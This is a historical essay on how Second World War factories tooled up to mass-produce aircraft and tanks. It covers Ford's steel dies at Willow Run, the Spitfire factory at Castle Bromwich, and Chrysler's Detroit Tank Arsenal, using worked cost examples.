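Aircraft builders needed only modest numbers of each part and commonly used dies of soft metal, such as kirksite, a zinc alloy. According to *T.O. 1-1A-9*, a later American military manual on aircraft metals, builders can cast soft dies quickly and cheaply, then melt them down and recast them. Ford chose hard steel dies like those it used for car bodies. Steel dies take longer to cut and finish, but they last much longer and keep their shape.

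The choice depends on how many identical parts a factory will make. Suppose, using invented figures, that each bomber needs two copies of a bracket and Ford expects to build 8,000 bombers.

| | Steel die | Soft die |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $4,000 | $800 |
| Parts before it wears out | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Time to make | 12 weeks | 2 weeks |

One steel die costs $4,000 and can make all 16,000 brackets. Ford would need eight soft dies to make the same number, at a total cost of $6,400. The two methods cost the same at 10,000 brackets, enough for 5,000 bombers, which would use up five soft dies. Steel is cheaper for a longer run, but the 1,200 bombers in the government's first request would have needed only two soft dies, at a cost of $1,600.

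If a design change after 1,000 bombers alters the bracket's shape, Ford has to scrap the steel die after only 4 per cent of its life and buy another, which brings the total cost of steel dies to $8,000. The first soft die has just worn out anyway, and seven more will finish the run, so the soft dies still cost $6,400 in total and are now the cheaper choice.

Ford would do even better to start with a soft die and switch to steel after the design change, which would cost $4,800. In general, a steel die saves money only if the factory makes more than 10,000 brackets to the same design. But in 1941 nobody knows which brackets will change, or when.

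Time could matter even more than money. After the change, the factory would wait twelve weeks for a new steel die but two weeks for a soft one. At one bomber an hour, working two nine-hour shifts a day, six days a week, Willow Run would build 108 bombers a week. If it waited the extra ten weeks for the steel die, it would have to build 1,080 more bombers with the old bracket or stop the line.

The example leaves out the main technical argument for steel dies, which cost per part does not reflect. A soft die changes shape as it wears, so later parts may differ slightly from earlier ones and need correcting by hand. Ford planned to employ thousands of people who had never worked in a factory, so it needed parts that would fit without correction.

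Later accounts differ on how well the steel dies worked. Trainor writes that they damaged the soft aluminium and that Ford had to scrap and redesign dies and machine tools at a cost of millions of dollars. The Henry Ford museum describes the dies as "more precise, longer lasting, and perfectly safe". The museum's account may favour the company, but Trainor gives no evidence of the damage and does not say how many dies Ford scrapped.

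Steel was probably a suitable material for the dies. *T.O. 1-1A-9* recommends hardened tool steel for large-scale production, and kirksite or plastic for medium and short runs. A steel die can spoil aluminium if its surface is rough or a corner is too tight. Both accounts could be partly right if some of the first dies scratched or tore the metal and Ford's toolmakers then corrected them. Managers certainly had to deal with die trouble of some kind. Ford's own record of its war work has separate chapters on following up dies and fixtures and on die repair, according to The Henry Ford's *Bibliography*.

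### How design changes affected the tooling

If the air force moves a gun mounting by three inches, the skin panel needs holes in new places, so the factory has to alter its drill jig. The frame behind the panel needs a different shape, and therefore a new die. Toolmakers must move the locating points on the assembly jig and change the gauge that inspectors use. Panels and frames already made become scrap unless the factory can rework them.

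At San Diego in 1941, a skilled mechanic could have made much of this change by hand, trimming the panel and drilling new holes on the aircraft. Building bombers that way was slow, but a design change made little tooling useless. Ford relied on specialized tools in place of the mechanic's skill, so it had to change the tools first. Design changes were therefore more disruptive in factories that had tooled up more completely.

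Ford could not simply refuse design changes, because Consolidated and the Army Air Forces (AAF, the Air Corps until June 1941) controlled the design. According to Trainor, the AAF ordered more improvements to the B-24 than to any other American warplane. Sorensen protested that mass production could not work under these conditions.

Manufacturers had asked for frozen designs from the start, and the Air Corps considered building its expansion around a few proven models. *The Production Record*, another chapter of the official air force history, explains why it could not. Crews needed more armour, guns, fuel or radio equipment as the enemy's tactics changed. Aircraft needed protection against sand in the desert and cold in the Arctic. A B-24 for hunting submarines needed different equipment from one for bombing cities.

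### Production blocks and modification centres

The compromise was to freeze the design for one block of aircraft at a time, saving up the less urgent changes and introducing them together in the next block. General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020) calls this a "semi-frozen design". Toolmakers could prepare the new dies and jigs while the old ones were still in use, so the factory did not have to stop the line for each change.

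Suppose ten design changes arrive over ten weeks, and each would stop part of the line for two days. Ford would lose up to 20 days if it made each change as it arrived. If it prepared the tooling in advance and made all ten changes together, it might lose only four or five days, but some aircraft would leave the factory without improvements that crews already needed.

Modification centres supplied those improvements afterwards. In 1941 General George Brett visited Britain and found that the British were making many changes to American aircraft after they arrived, which strained British depots. He wanted the work done before shipment. The first American centre opened at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in late January 1942, and twelve were working by July. The AAF had expected the aircraft manufacturers to run the centres, but they had no spare capacity, so airlines with maintenance shops took on much of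 the work.

At their peak the modification centres employed more than 45,000 people, slightly more than Willow Run did at its peak, though the centres served the whole aircraft programme. A modification could take from a dozen hours to many hundreds, and heavy bombers needed the most work. Mechanics often had to open up a finished aircraft to reach a place that had been easy to reach on the assembly line.

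Bombers leaving Willow Run were not always ready for combat. One bomber an hour was the factory's rate of output, but some of the modifications that would have slowed the line were made elsewhere. *The Production Record* concludes, however, that before 1944 the AAF could not have cut this outside work substantially without unacceptable delays in production. By the end of August 1944, output was high enough for the AAF and the B-24's makers to agree that the makers would install modifications during production.

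According to Trainor, Ford and the AAF agreed on a compromise over design changes in the first quarter of 1943. Ford would build bombers to more predictable designs, and the finished aircraft would fly to modification centres for further work. Output rose quickly over the next few months. That fits the view that design changes had been a serious obstacle, but Ford made other improvements at the same time.

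### Labour, housing and management

Willow Run's poor start was a public embarrassment. In February 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated the war programme, announced an inquiry into Willow Run and a Curtiss-Wright plant because there was "virtually no production at either plant" (Evening Post, *Plane Production at New U.S. Plants*, 1943). People had begun calling the factory "Willit Run". Time noted that it snowed in Detroit the day after Charles E. Wilson of the War Production Board predicted 500 bombers a month "by the time the next snow flies".

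Ford blamed the shortfall on design changes, government regulations, late materials, strikes and a shortage of workers and housing. It had good evidence on labour. Edsel Ford told Truman's committee that more than 10,000 people had left since the summer of 1942, 5,000 of them for the armed forces. *Delay In Willow Run Production* (Northern Advocate, 1943) reports that members of the committee agreed after their visit that manpower and design changes had caused the shortfall. They also thought the plant had improved greatly over the previous year.

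The turnover left Willow Run with an inexperienced workforce. Employment rose from 22,435 in June 1942 to 37,133 in February 1943. Ford also had to replace 10,000 workers who left, so it must have hired about 25,000 people in those eight months. Between 40 and 67 per cent of the February workforce had therefore worked there for less than eight months, depending on how many of those who left were recent recruits.

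Ford was partly responsible for this. Sorensen had chosen a rural site about 30 miles from Detroit, where most of the region's workers lived. Henry Ford at first resisted new housing for workers, and the first public dormitories did not open until February 1943. Federal agencies were also to blame. They spent much of 1942 revising a plan for 6,000 permanent homes, cutting it to 2,500 and then replacing it with temporary buildings.

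In September 1943 union leaders called Willow Run "one of the outstanding failures of this war" and blamed its managers, according to the news report *Running Of Ford Bomber Plant*. They criticised Ford's labour policy and its slow final assembly, which they said had forced it to send many aircraft elsewhere for completion. The original plan had been for Ford to send out knock-down sets, which weakens the last complaint. The union also had its own disputes with the company, but the AAF too had confronted Ford in August over its repeated failure to meet production schedules.

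Ford's confidence in its car-making methods caused some of the trouble. *The Production Record* found that Ford started production later than most airframe manufacturers and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had first sought. General Aviation News reports that engineers from Consolidated (later Convair) had to correct Ford's method of making holes, which it had carried over from cars. Sorensen later wrote that Willow Run "came through on schedule", which is hard to reconcile with the AAF's complaint.

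Tooling is the best explanation for the delay before September 1942. The plant had begun making parts by November 1941 at the latest, so the building was no longer holding up production. By June 1942 it had more than 22,000 employees, though many were probably in training or still installing equipment. Completing a bomber required a full set of parts, which the plant could not make without thousands of dies and jigs that worked together. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* found more generally that firms new to a complicated weapon had serious problems, especially with tooling, that delayed quantity production.

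The evidence on what limited production is less clear after the first bomber. Inexperienced workers and design changes must both have slowed production, and each made the other worse, because a new recruit who had learned one operation might have to learn it again when the part changed. But a larger workforce cannot explain much of the later rise in output. Employment grew by only 14 per cent between February and June 1943, while monthly output rose sixfold between January and June. By the end of the year employment was slightly below its June level, yet output more than doubled between June and March 1944.

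Subcontracting is one reason Ford could do this. In April 1943 it agreed to move some of the work away from Willow Run, and it eventually used almost 1,000 other Ford plants and outside suppliers, whose workers do not appear in Willow Run's employment figures. Moving the work relieved the local shortages of labour and housing, but it also meant moving tools or making new ones. This was easier once the dies worked and the designs had settled.

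### What the tooling achieved

Once it was working, the tooling was very productive. In its best month, Willow Run built 453 bombers in 468 working hours, or one every 62 minutes. It assembled about half of all the B-24s built in 1944. The price of a Ford B-24 fell from $238,000 in 1942 to $137,000 in 1944, a drop of 42 per cent.

Other factories also improved quickly, so Ford's dies cannot explain all of the improvement at Willow Run. At Consolidated's San Diego plant, the labour needed for a B-24 airframe fell from 24,800 hours in January 1943 to 14,500 a year later, also a drop of 42 per cent, according to *The Production Record*. The comparison is loose, because the price of a bomber includes materials and equipment as well as labour. Consolidated had also changed its methods since Sorensen's visit, but it made this saving without starting from Ford's plan.

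Ford's approach produced most of its bombers late in the war. Willow Run built 5,476 of its 6,792 complete B-24s in 1944 and 1945. A factory with softer, cheaper tooling might have delivered more in 1942 and 1943, though it would probably have had a lower peak output and needed more skilled labour. By September 1944 Ford was planning to build 650 bombers a month, but the AAF already had more B-24s than it needed, and the government cut the order.

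## The Spitfire at Castle Bromwich

In 1938 Lord Nuffield, the owner of the car maker Morris Motors, agreed to run a new government factory at Castle Bromwich, near Birmingham, that would mass-produce the Spitfire fighter. Supermarine, a Southampton firm that belonged to the armaments group Vickers, had designed the aircraft. By the spring of 1940 the factory had still not finished a single Spitfire, and the government soon handed it over to Vickers. The factory eventually built more than half of all Spitfires.

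### From approval to the first aircraft

The government approved the factory during the expansion that followed Germany's annexation of Austria in March 1938. Its planned capacity was 240 Spitfires a month, according to Sebastian Ritchie's doctoral thesis, *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41*, which draws on the aircraft firms' archives. Two years earlier the Air Ministry had wanted only 300 Spitfires in total, less than six weeks' output at the factory's full rate.

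According to the Birmingham Civic Society, the budget doubled to more than £4 million, and the factory delivered its first 10 Spitfires in June 1940, followed by 23 in July, 37 in August and 56 in September. The transfer to Vickers is more likely to have happened in late May or June than in March, the date the society gives, because other accounts credit Lord Beaverbrook with it, and he became Minister of Aircraft Production on 17 May. Warwickshire Industrial Archaeology Society's *Wartime Shadow Factory System* reports that no finished Spitfire had left the factory by early June.

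Castle Bromwich may not have built even June's ten aircraft. R6915 (2021), an anonymous contributor to an aviation forum, claims that Supermarine built them at its Woolston works in Southampton. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but sending finished aircraft to Castle Bromwich would have been an easy way to show quick results. If the claim is right, the factory's own first deliveries came in July.

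Castle Bromwich built 12,129 Spitfires in all. If the factory made nearly all of them between June 1940 and August 1945, it averaged about 190 a month, 80 per cent of the planned rate, despite its slow start. It also built just over 300 Lancaster bombers, according to Warwickshire Industrial Archaeology Society's *The Castle Bromwich Aircraft Factory*.

The factory made its first deliveries 18 to 26 months after approval, depending on when in 1938 the government approved it. That was not unusual for a new plant. Ford took about 20 months to complete its first B-24 and 21 months to deliver its first Merlins from Manchester. But other British factories started faster when they could copy an aircraft already in production. Gloster began building Hurricane fighters twelve months after receiving its orders, using jigs and tools that Hawker and A.V. Roe had made. Vickers agreed in October 1938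 to set up a new factory at Chester for its Wellington bomber, sent it parts from its main works, and had the first aircraft in assembly by the end of 1939.

### A wing that was hard to build

Supermarine had already had great trouble producing the Spitfire. The fuselage was fairly ordinary, but the designers had given the wing an elliptical outline to make it strong, light and aerodynamically efficient, with room for eight guns. One set of tools can make many identical ribs for a rectangular wing, but the Spitfire's wing narrowed along a curve towards the tip, so successive ribs differed in length and outline, and the skin had to follow curved edges. Ritchie found that the design took 340,000 hours of work, compared with about 180,000 for a typical single-engined fighter.

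Wings were the largest job on most aircraft. Mensforth put them at 40 to 45 per cent of the work on the parts an airframe contractor normally made, and the fuselage and engine installation at 30 to 35 per cent. Problems with the wing therefore affected a large part of the Spitfire programme.

The Air Ministry made matters worse by dividing the work among ten subcontractors, probably before Supermarine had finished the design. A small drawing office prepared the production drawings under great pressure, and an error in the wing construction emerged only shortly before the first production aircraft was due. Subcontractors had to scrap many parts. At the end of March 1938 Supermarine had 35 completed fuselages but had received only four sets of wings. It duplicated the wing jigs and extended night and Sunday work, but the RAF received only 132 Spitfires by April 1939, instead of the 225 first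 planned.

Castle Bromwich needed far more wing jigs because it was planning for a much higher rate. According to Mensforth, a large component stayed in its assembly jig for between one shift and about eight. If a Spitfire wing took four shifts and the factory worked 50 shifts a month, each jig could produce 12.5 wings a month, so 240 aircraft a month would require 20 jigs for left wings and 20 for right wings. Halving the time in the jig would halve the number of jigs. The wing jigs would also need spars and other subassemblies built in smaller jigs, and moving one fitting on both wings could mean altering 40 jigs.

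### Why Castle Bromwich was late

Accounts disagree about what caused the delay. The Warwickshire Industrial Archaeology Society blames the scale of the modifications that Supermarine introduced to meet new operational requirements, and thinks the government removed Nuffield's team "perhaps slightly unfairly". The Birmingham Civic Society blames the team for trying to build Spitfires like cars and ignoring the original designs.

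Ritchie mainly blames design for British aircraft firms, including Supermarine, missing their targets between 1936 and 1938. The firms were learning to build all-metal monoplanes and could not tool up properly until each design had settled. Jigs and tools sometimes arrived more than a year late, partly because toolmakers were scarce. He thinks the Air Ministry was mostly wrong to blame inefficient management for the delays. However, he considers the Spitfire's design settled enough by 1939 for the government to increase output simply by adding factories such as Castle Bromwich. Faulty drawings are therefore a weaker explanation for Nuffield's delay than for Supermarine's.

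Castle Bromwich, like Willow Run, relied more on tools than on experienced workers, so modifications could still have hurt it more than they hurt Supermarine. Nuffield's managers also preferred their own drawings and tools to Supermarine's. This approach could succeed, as it did when Ford redrew the Merlin, but it added work and made it harder to keep up with Supermarine's changes.

The early deliveries suggest that tooling was no longer the main obstacle by May 1940. The new managers could not have designed and made thousands of tools in a few weeks, so most of the equipment, and probably many partly finished aircraft, must have been there already. Vickers brought in experienced aircraft workers who could use these to produce complete Spitfires. The deliveries therefore support the criticism of Nuffield's management in the last months before the transfer, but they are much weaker evidence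 about 1938 and 1939, when the factory was still being built and tools were hard to get.

Labour disputes and supply shortages also caused trouble. Workers at Castle Bromwich threatened strikes over pay, although they did not stop production completely. In September 1939 a shortage of engine accessories disrupted Spitfire production. Early in 1940, light-alloy extrusions (lengths of metal forced through a shaped opening) were so scarce that the aircraft industry almost stopped taking on workers. A new factory with few stocks would have found it particularly hard to increase output in those months.

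Other car makers did well with airframes, so Nuffield's background in cars does not explain the failure. Rootes ran a shadow factory at Speke, near Liverpool, that built Blenheim bombers. Bristol, which had designed the Blenheim, was too busy to help much, so Rootes did most of the technical planning itself and adapted the methods to a larger output. Together, Speke and a similar factory run by Austin delivered 970 aircraft in 1939, or 12 per cent of British production. But they had started about two years before Castle Bromwich, and Austin was building the Battle, a bomber that was already obsolete.

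### Cheaper tools for shorter runs

Brinkworth (2018) explains in *On the planning of British aircraft production for the Second World War* that between the wars the Air Ministry shared its limited orders among the few surviving British airframe firms, and rarely bought more than two of any experimental machine. When rearmament began in 1935, the largest contracts for new monoplanes were for 150 aircraft. Few firms could justify expensive tooling for such small orders.

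Ritchie's figures for Spitfire parts show how the best choice between press tools and simpler bench tools changed with the number of aircraft. Press tools shape a part mechanically, while bench tools leave more work to be done by hand.

| Aircraft built | Cost with press tools (pence) | Cost with bench tools (pence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 385 | 225 |
| 300 | 133 | 100 |
| 500 | 82 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 57 |

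These costs fit a fixed sum for tools plus a constant cost per aircraft. The press tools cost about 37,900 pence (£158), and the parts made with them cost 6 pence per aircraft. The bench tools cost about 18,700 pence (£78), and the parts cost 38 pence per aircraft. The totals are equal at about 600 aircraft, when the saving of 32 pence per aircraft has covered the extra 19,200 pence for press tools.

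For the original 300 Spitfires, bench tools were a quarter cheaper than press tools. At Castle Bromwich's planned rate, press tools would have paid for themselves in two and a half months. But Mensforth estimated that the average British assembly factory made only about ten aircraft a week. At that rate, a similar part would have had to stay unchanged for nearly 14 months for press tools to pay for themselves. Cheaper tools were therefore often the right choice, even ignoring the time they saved.

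Firms also found ways to mechanise the work without buying a costly die for every part. The most important was the rubber press. Even a fairly small one, of 2,500 tons, cost £18,500, but when a design changed, the firm had to replace only a cheap punch. The Ministry of Aircraft Production and its contractors acquired 56 of these presses during the war. To cut sheet metal, toolmakers bent thin steel strips to the outline of a part and set them in hardwood, a method taken from the printing trade. Firms could assemble some tools from standard sections without using their most skilled toolmakers.

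Better planning could reduce the number of jigs as well. Handley Page divided its bombers into many sections and installed pipes, wiring and equipment before joining them, so it needed the big jigs only for assembly. It built eight Harrow bombers a month with one set of fuselage jigs, while Armstrong Whitworth used sixteen fuselage jigs to build its Whitley more slowly. In 1937 Handley Page's sales per worker were £603, compared with £324 at Armstrong Whitworth. The aircraft were different, so jigs cannot account for all of this gap. A firm with fewer jigs also had fewer to alter when a design changed.

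Factories usually made a month's worth of aircraft parts at a time, though they often made two or three months' worth of small parts together. Larger batches saved setting-up time, but a design change could leave more finished parts to alter or scrap. Important modifications to one fighter averaged 6.2 a month in 1942 and 9.8 in 1943. British factories generally introduced modifications during production and accepted some disruption, while American firms more often left them to modification centres.

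Mensforth thought that production methods in Britain and the United States were technically similar, and both countries had made progress by finding cheaper tools for cutting and forming metal. The high-speed router, for example, came from the United States. But American firms used more press tools because they built in larger quantities. One type of American bomber was built with more than 13,000 of them.

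### What Britain gained and lost

Mensforth compared the weight of airframe, including spares, that each employee produced in a month, and found that American workers produced considerably more than British workers. He then estimated what British workers would have achieved if their factories had built aircraft at the American rate.

| | 1943 (pounds per employee per month) | 1944 (pounds per employee per month) |
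|---|---|---|
| Britain | 49 | 62 |
| United States | 69 | 110 |
| Britain, adjusted for scale | 86 | 109 |

The adjustment uses a rule of thumb that each doubling of output cuts the labour per aircraft by 20 per cent. American assembly factories made nearly 60 aircraft a week, about six times the British average. Six times is a little over two and a half doublings, which would cut the labour per aircraft to about 56 per cent of its original level and raise output per worker by nearly 80 per cent, though Mensforth used 75 per cent.

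On these figures, scale could account for almost the whole American lead in 1944. This is not proof that it did, because the rule is approximate and Britain could not have had larger factories without giving something up. American figures also usually left out modification centres, which sometimes added 10 per cent or more to the labour. Adding 10 per cent to the American workforce in 1944 would cut the American lead from 77 to 61 per cent.

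Two British factories that built the same aircraft with very similar equipment provide a more direct test. One built about 15 a week and the other 55, and the faster one used about half as much labour per aircraft. The 80 per cent rule would have predicted a saving of only a third. Mensforth did not name the factories, but the faster one may well have been Castle Bromwich. A rate of 55 a week is 238 a month, almost exactly what was planned there, and Mensforth was vice-chairman of Westland, which also built Spitfires.

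The two factories had such similar tools that lighter tooling cannot explain the difference between them. People worked faster at the factory making 55 a week because each could specialise in a narrower task and get more practice at it. Britain spread its production across many types of aircraft and many small factories, the latter partly because it feared bombing. In 1943, its 54 main factories were making 32 types, half of which had entered production since 1940. Heavier dies alone would not have brought British output per worker up to the American level.

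With light tooling, British firms still formed much of their sheet metal by hand early in the war, which took skilled workers who were already scarce. Jigs and tools made up at most about 10 per cent of an aircraft's cost in a long production run, so cheaper ones could save only a little money. Saving toolmakers' time and losing fewer weeks to design changes mattered more.

Those savings helped Britain keep improving aircraft already in production. The Air Ministry had expected Hawker's Typhoon to replace the Spitfire in 1941, but later Spitfires consistently outclassed it as a fighter. The Spitfire's airframe grew about 15 per cent heavier between 1939 and 1943–44, and factories built it throughout the war. Britain could therefore keep a competitive fighter without retooling all its Spitfire factories for a completely new one.

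The German car maker Adam Opel was less fortunate. Ritchie notes that by the time it had finished tooling up for one aircraft, the design was already becoming obsolete, and the firm soon received orders to tool up for a newer one.

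## Tanks: the Detroit arsenal and British production

In August 1940 the car maker Chrysler agreed to run a new government tank factory near Detroit, although its engineers had seen their first tank only that summer. The Detroit Tank Arsenal had a pilot tank running eight months later, and in December 1942 it built 907 tanks. It was short of machine tools for much of that time but came fairly close to its early targets. In Britain, a shortage of machine tools probably did less harm to tank production than hurried designs, the priority given to aircraft and the number of different tank types.

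### From a wooden model to a pilot tank

The American army had so few tanks that soldiers on manoeuvres in 1939 and 1940 used trucks to represent them (Gropman 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*). William Knudsen, who was directing defence production, asked Chrysler's president, K. T. Keller, to build tanks in quantity. According to Bos and Talbot (2001), in *Enough and On Time*, the two men chose a new factory because Knudsen thought mass production would be easier under one roof and Chrysler wanted to keep the idle space in its own plants for cars. Chrysler also did not want to own a useless tank factory after the war.

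The government agreed to spend $21 million on building and equipping the plant, and Chrysler agreed to make tanks for $33,500 each. According to World War II Database's *Detroit Arsenal Tank Plant*, Chrysler had a contract for 1,000 tanks by late 1940. At that price the tanks would cost $33.5 million, so the plant would cost nearly two-thirds as much as the tanks.

Chrysler's engineers collected the blueprints of the army's newest medium tank, the M2A1, from an arsenal at Rock Island, Illinois. They then built a full-size wooden model in four and a half weeks. Such a model lets planners see how the parts fit together, and where workers will have to reach, before anyone cuts metal.

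The army decided that the M2A1 was obsolete and replaced it with a larger tank, the M3, before Chrysler had made any M2A1s. Time's *Army Good Old Ordnance* criticised the Ordnance Department, the army's weapons branch, for having no outstanding tank design ready, though it also blamed nearly 20 years of small budgets. The change probably disrupted Chrysler's work only slightly, because the firm did not yet have a factory or much tooling, and standard machines could make parts for either tank.

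Engineers planned the plant's layout while builders put up the walls. The plant needed more than 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 jigs and fixtures. According to Defense Media Network, a medium tank had about 4,500 individual parts, so there were nearly two jigs or fixtures for each part. That is close to Mensforth's estimate for aircraft, although the arsenal did not make every part itself.

| Date | Progress at the Detroit arsenal |
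|---|---|
| 15 August 1940 | Army and Chrysler sign the contract |
| 11 September 1940 | Ground preparation begins |
| November 1940 | Steel frame starts to go up |
| Late January 1941 | Heavy machinery starts to arrive |
| 11 April 1941 | Pilot M3 drives a short distance |
| Early September 1941 | Output of 5 tanks a day |
| Early December 1941 | 500th tank |
| About April 1942 | 2,000th tank |
| July 1942 | M4 starts to replace the M3 |
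| December 1942 | Record monthly output of 907 |
| Whole of 1943 | Output of 6,612 |

The figure for September 1941 comes from Time's *Chrysler's Sideshow* (1941), and the rest come from Bos and Talbot.

Workers moved machinery in before the building's last wall was up, and a steam locomotive heated the plant for several weeks. The first machines arrived only five and a half months after the contract, when tool builders had a backlog of about a year. Chrysler must have received some priority over other customers, or bought common types that builders were already making.

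The arsenal finished its pilot tank before it was ready for quantity production, when it had only 230 hourly workers. *Chrysler Kokomo Transmission Plant During World War Two*, from The American Automobile Industry in World War Two, dates regular production of the M3 from July 1941, three months after the pilot.

### The wait for the last machines

In early September 1941 the arsenal was making five tanks a day, a third of the 15 a day it planned to make by February. Yet it already had 80 per cent of the machines it needed for the higher rate, according to Time.

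A few missing machines could account for this gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that the plant needed nine large boring mills to make 15 tanks a day and had received three. It could make no more than five tanks a day, even if it had every lathe and drill it needed. But the plant had been in regular production for only about two months, so new workers and shortages of parts probably slowed it as well.

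Jigs and fixtures seem to have been less of a problem by then. Chrysler told visiting reporters that it had installed 9,000 machines, tools and fixtures, compared with about 9,500 machine tools, jigs and fixtures in the original layout. If a fifth of the 1,000 machine tools had not arrived, about 200 of the 500 missing items were machine tools, and Chrysler lacked only about 300 of its 8,500 jigs and fixtures. This estimate is rough because it relies on round numbers from a publicity tour.

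Neither Time nor Keller named the missing machines, but they were probably the largest ones. *Production Goes to War* observed that the giant press that formed a tank's turret took longer to build than the tank, and that the boring mill for the turret ring took longer still. Few firms built machines of this size, and a car company had little use for them, so Chrysler could not easily take them from its other plants. It could reuse its existing machines more easily for the Bofors anti-aircraft gun, for which it took half of the 900 machine tools from its car assembly lines.

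Keller recalled after the war that "we never once had all of the machine tools" in the schedules. He was probably right, but the schedules kept rising, so the factory could be short of machines even while its output grew quickly. The arsenal went from its 500th tank to its 2,000th in about 20 weeks, or roughly 75 a week. In a six-day week that is an average of 12 or 13 a day, not far below the 15 Chrysler had planned. The shortage of machines therefore cannot have delayed the original programme by more than a few months.

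If the arsenal worked 25 days in September 1941, it made about 125 tanks that month. By December 1942 it was making more than seven times as many a month, so output had doubled about every five months.

The arsenal did this with fewer than 5,400 employees, or about six for each tank it built that month, too few to have machined and assembled whole tanks. More than 700 suppliers were sending parts by then, and the plant that Keller had called "self-contained" had become mainly a place for final assembly. Much of the demand for machine tools had moved to the suppliers, and a supplier that lacked a gear cutter could still delay tank production in Detroit.

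In 1943 the arsenal averaged 551 tanks a month, 39 per cent below its monthly record. A lack of machine tools cannot explain the fall, because the plant had already made far more in a month. The more likely reason is that the army often changed what it wanted.

After 1945 the plant still had machines but did not always produce tanks quickly. During the Korean War, Time's *ARMAMENT* compared two 18-month periods. In the first, Chrysler built the factory from nothing and made 729 tanks. In the second, the army itself ran the fully equipped factory and made far fewer. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the army was trying to make a new model, but management and design clearly mattered even when the machines were in place.

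### Gears, turret rings and large castings

A tank has far fewer parts than a bomber, but many are thick, heavy pieces of steel that need a lot of machining. The hardest job was probably making the transmission and final drive, which carry power from the engine to the tracks. According to Chrysler's label on the Detroit Public Library photograph *Workers assembling transmission and final drive on M4 military tank*, they accounted for more than half of the mechanical work in a tank. The transmission lets the driver change the ratio between engine speed and track speed. The final drive is the last set of gears, which further reduces speed and increases turning force.

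To make one of these gears, a machinist turns a forged steel blank on a lathe. A gear-cutting machine then cuts the teeth, rotating the blank in step with the cutter so that every tooth has the same shape and spacing. A furnace hardens the gear, but the heat can distort it slightly, so some gears need grinding afterwards. If the teeth do not match closely, a few carry most of the load and may break.

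Tank makers and aircraft engine makers both wanted gear-cutting machines, and a lathe could not do the same work nearly as fast. To get more from the machines they had, American tank makers used a standard transmission even in tanks with different engines. Chrysler used the transmissions it made and also sold them to other tank makers. This allowed longer runs of each gear and saved other firms from tooling up for the same work, but trouble at one transmission plant could affect several tank factories.

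The turret ring had a simpler shape but had to be very accurate. The turret turns on a large bearing in the roof of the hull. If the ring is slightly oval or uneven, the turret can stick or wobble, which makes the gun hard to aim. The ring is too wide for most lathes, so a machinist lays it flat on the rotating table of a vertical boring mill and lowers the cutter on to it.

*Production Goes to War* gives the permitted error as two-thousandths of an inch. The M4's ring was about 69 inches across, and warming the steel by 5 degrees Fahrenheit would widen it by slightly more than that (69 × 5 × 0.0000065 = 0.0022 inch). Machinists working to this limit had to allow for the heat of cutting when they measured the ring.

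Large castings, such as turrets and gear housings, took up big machines for a different reason. A casting leaves the mould with a rough surface and small errors in its dimensions. Machinists have to cut flat faces only where other parts bolt on, and bore the shaft holes in exact alignment. They prefer to do as much of this as possible without moving the casting, because each reclamping may introduce a new error. A multi-ton casting can therefore occupy a boring mill or planer for a long time, including the time needed to lift it into position and level it.

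Locomotive builders were used to this kind of work. According to Time's *Tanks Please*, Baldwin Locomotive and American Locomotive were already making medium tanks when Ford and General Motors decided to join Chrysler. Total American output, including light tanks, was then about 400 a month, and the army's original estimates had been lower.

### Changing from the M3 to the M4

The M3 was a stopgap with its main gun in the side of the hull, so the crew often had to turn the whole tank to aim. The M4, or Sherman, had its main gun in a fully rotating turret but kept much of the M3's chassis and drive.

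This made the change of model easier for the machine shop. Gear cutters could keep making transmissions, and standard lathes and drills could take new fixtures. The new turret and upper hull needed their own jigs, fixtures and gauges. The equipment for the M3's side gun became useless, and some boring mills may have been too small for the new turret ring.

Chrysler was already tooling up for the M4 by early September 1941, when it was making five M3s a day, and it started building M4s the following July. Preparing the new tooling therefore took at least ten months, but for most of that time it did not reduce production. The firm also began building a second assembly bay in March 1942, which presumably gave it room to set up for one model while it finished the other. *The American Automobile Industry in World War Two* dates the last M3s to August 1942, so the two models overlapped for about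 a month.

Donald Nelson of the War Production Board called the changeover "the most amazing production job" he had ever seen. It was a considerable achievement, but it meant that Chrysler kept building a seriously flawed tank for most of a year. Stopping the M3 in September 1941 to concentrate on the M4 would have meant giving up more than 1,500 tanks. It might not have brought the M4 much sooner either, because extra workers could not do much to shorten the wait for a press or a boring mill.

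### Five car engines in one tank

Early medium tanks usually had a radial aircraft engine, with its cylinders arranged in a circle. Aircraft factories wanted the same engines and machine tools. Rogan described how Continental Motors increased its output with converted equipment. For example, it bored crankcase holes on a milling machine, using a fixture that an operator turned by hand to each new position.

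Chrysler avoided much of the problem by using a car engine it could already make in large numbers. *Chrysler A57 Multibank Tank Engine* (Pearce, 2012) describes how the company's engineers fixed five six-cylinder engines round a central crankcase, one upright at the top and two on each side. Each engine kept its own crankshaft, which turned a gear, and all five gears drove a single larger one in the middle. The resulting 30-cylinder engine produced about 445 horsepower.

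Car-engine tooling could make the cylinder blocks, heads, pistons, connecting rods and crankshafts, which included most of the parts that were slow to machine. Chrysler changed the cylinder heads slightly to lower the compression (AutoSpeed, 2008), but this was a small job compared with tooling up for a new engine. Chrysler made 9,965 multibanks between April 1942 and September 1943, containing almost 300,000 pistons and as many connecting rods.

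The engine did need some new tooling for the large iron crankcase, the gears and the output shaft. Each engine had six main gears that an ordinary engine did not need, and their V-shaped teeth were harder to cut than straight ones. Total production required about 60,000 of these extra gears, at a time when tank transmissions also needed gear-cutting machines. Chrysler had reduced its need for new cylinder-making equipment partly by doing more gear cutting, for which capacity was also scarce.

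It was still a quick solution. By Pearce's account, the first tank with the new engine appeared on 3 June 1942, nine months after the first discussion, and production of the engine had started two months earlier. Packard took 11 months to get its first Merlin running, even with a finished design. The Merlin was a far more demanding engine, and Chrysler started with parts it already knew how to make.

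Timing also helped. Chrysler began work on the engine around September 1941, before the United States entered the war. Car production stopped in February 1942, so the car-engine lines had spare capacity shortly before Chrysler needed it for the multibank. The idea would have been much less useful if those lines had still been busy with cars or if Chrysler had already moved their machines to other weapons.

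The multibank was heavy, weighing 5,244 pounds with its radiator, fan and clutch, or about 7 per cent of the tank's weight. The M4A4, the version of the M4 that used it, also needed a longer hull, but its performance was acceptable. In the specifications reproduced in *British Tank Production, 1934-1945* (Coombs, 2011), the M4A4 has the same top speed as an M4 with a 500-horsepower Ford engine and a longer range, 150 miles compared with 100.

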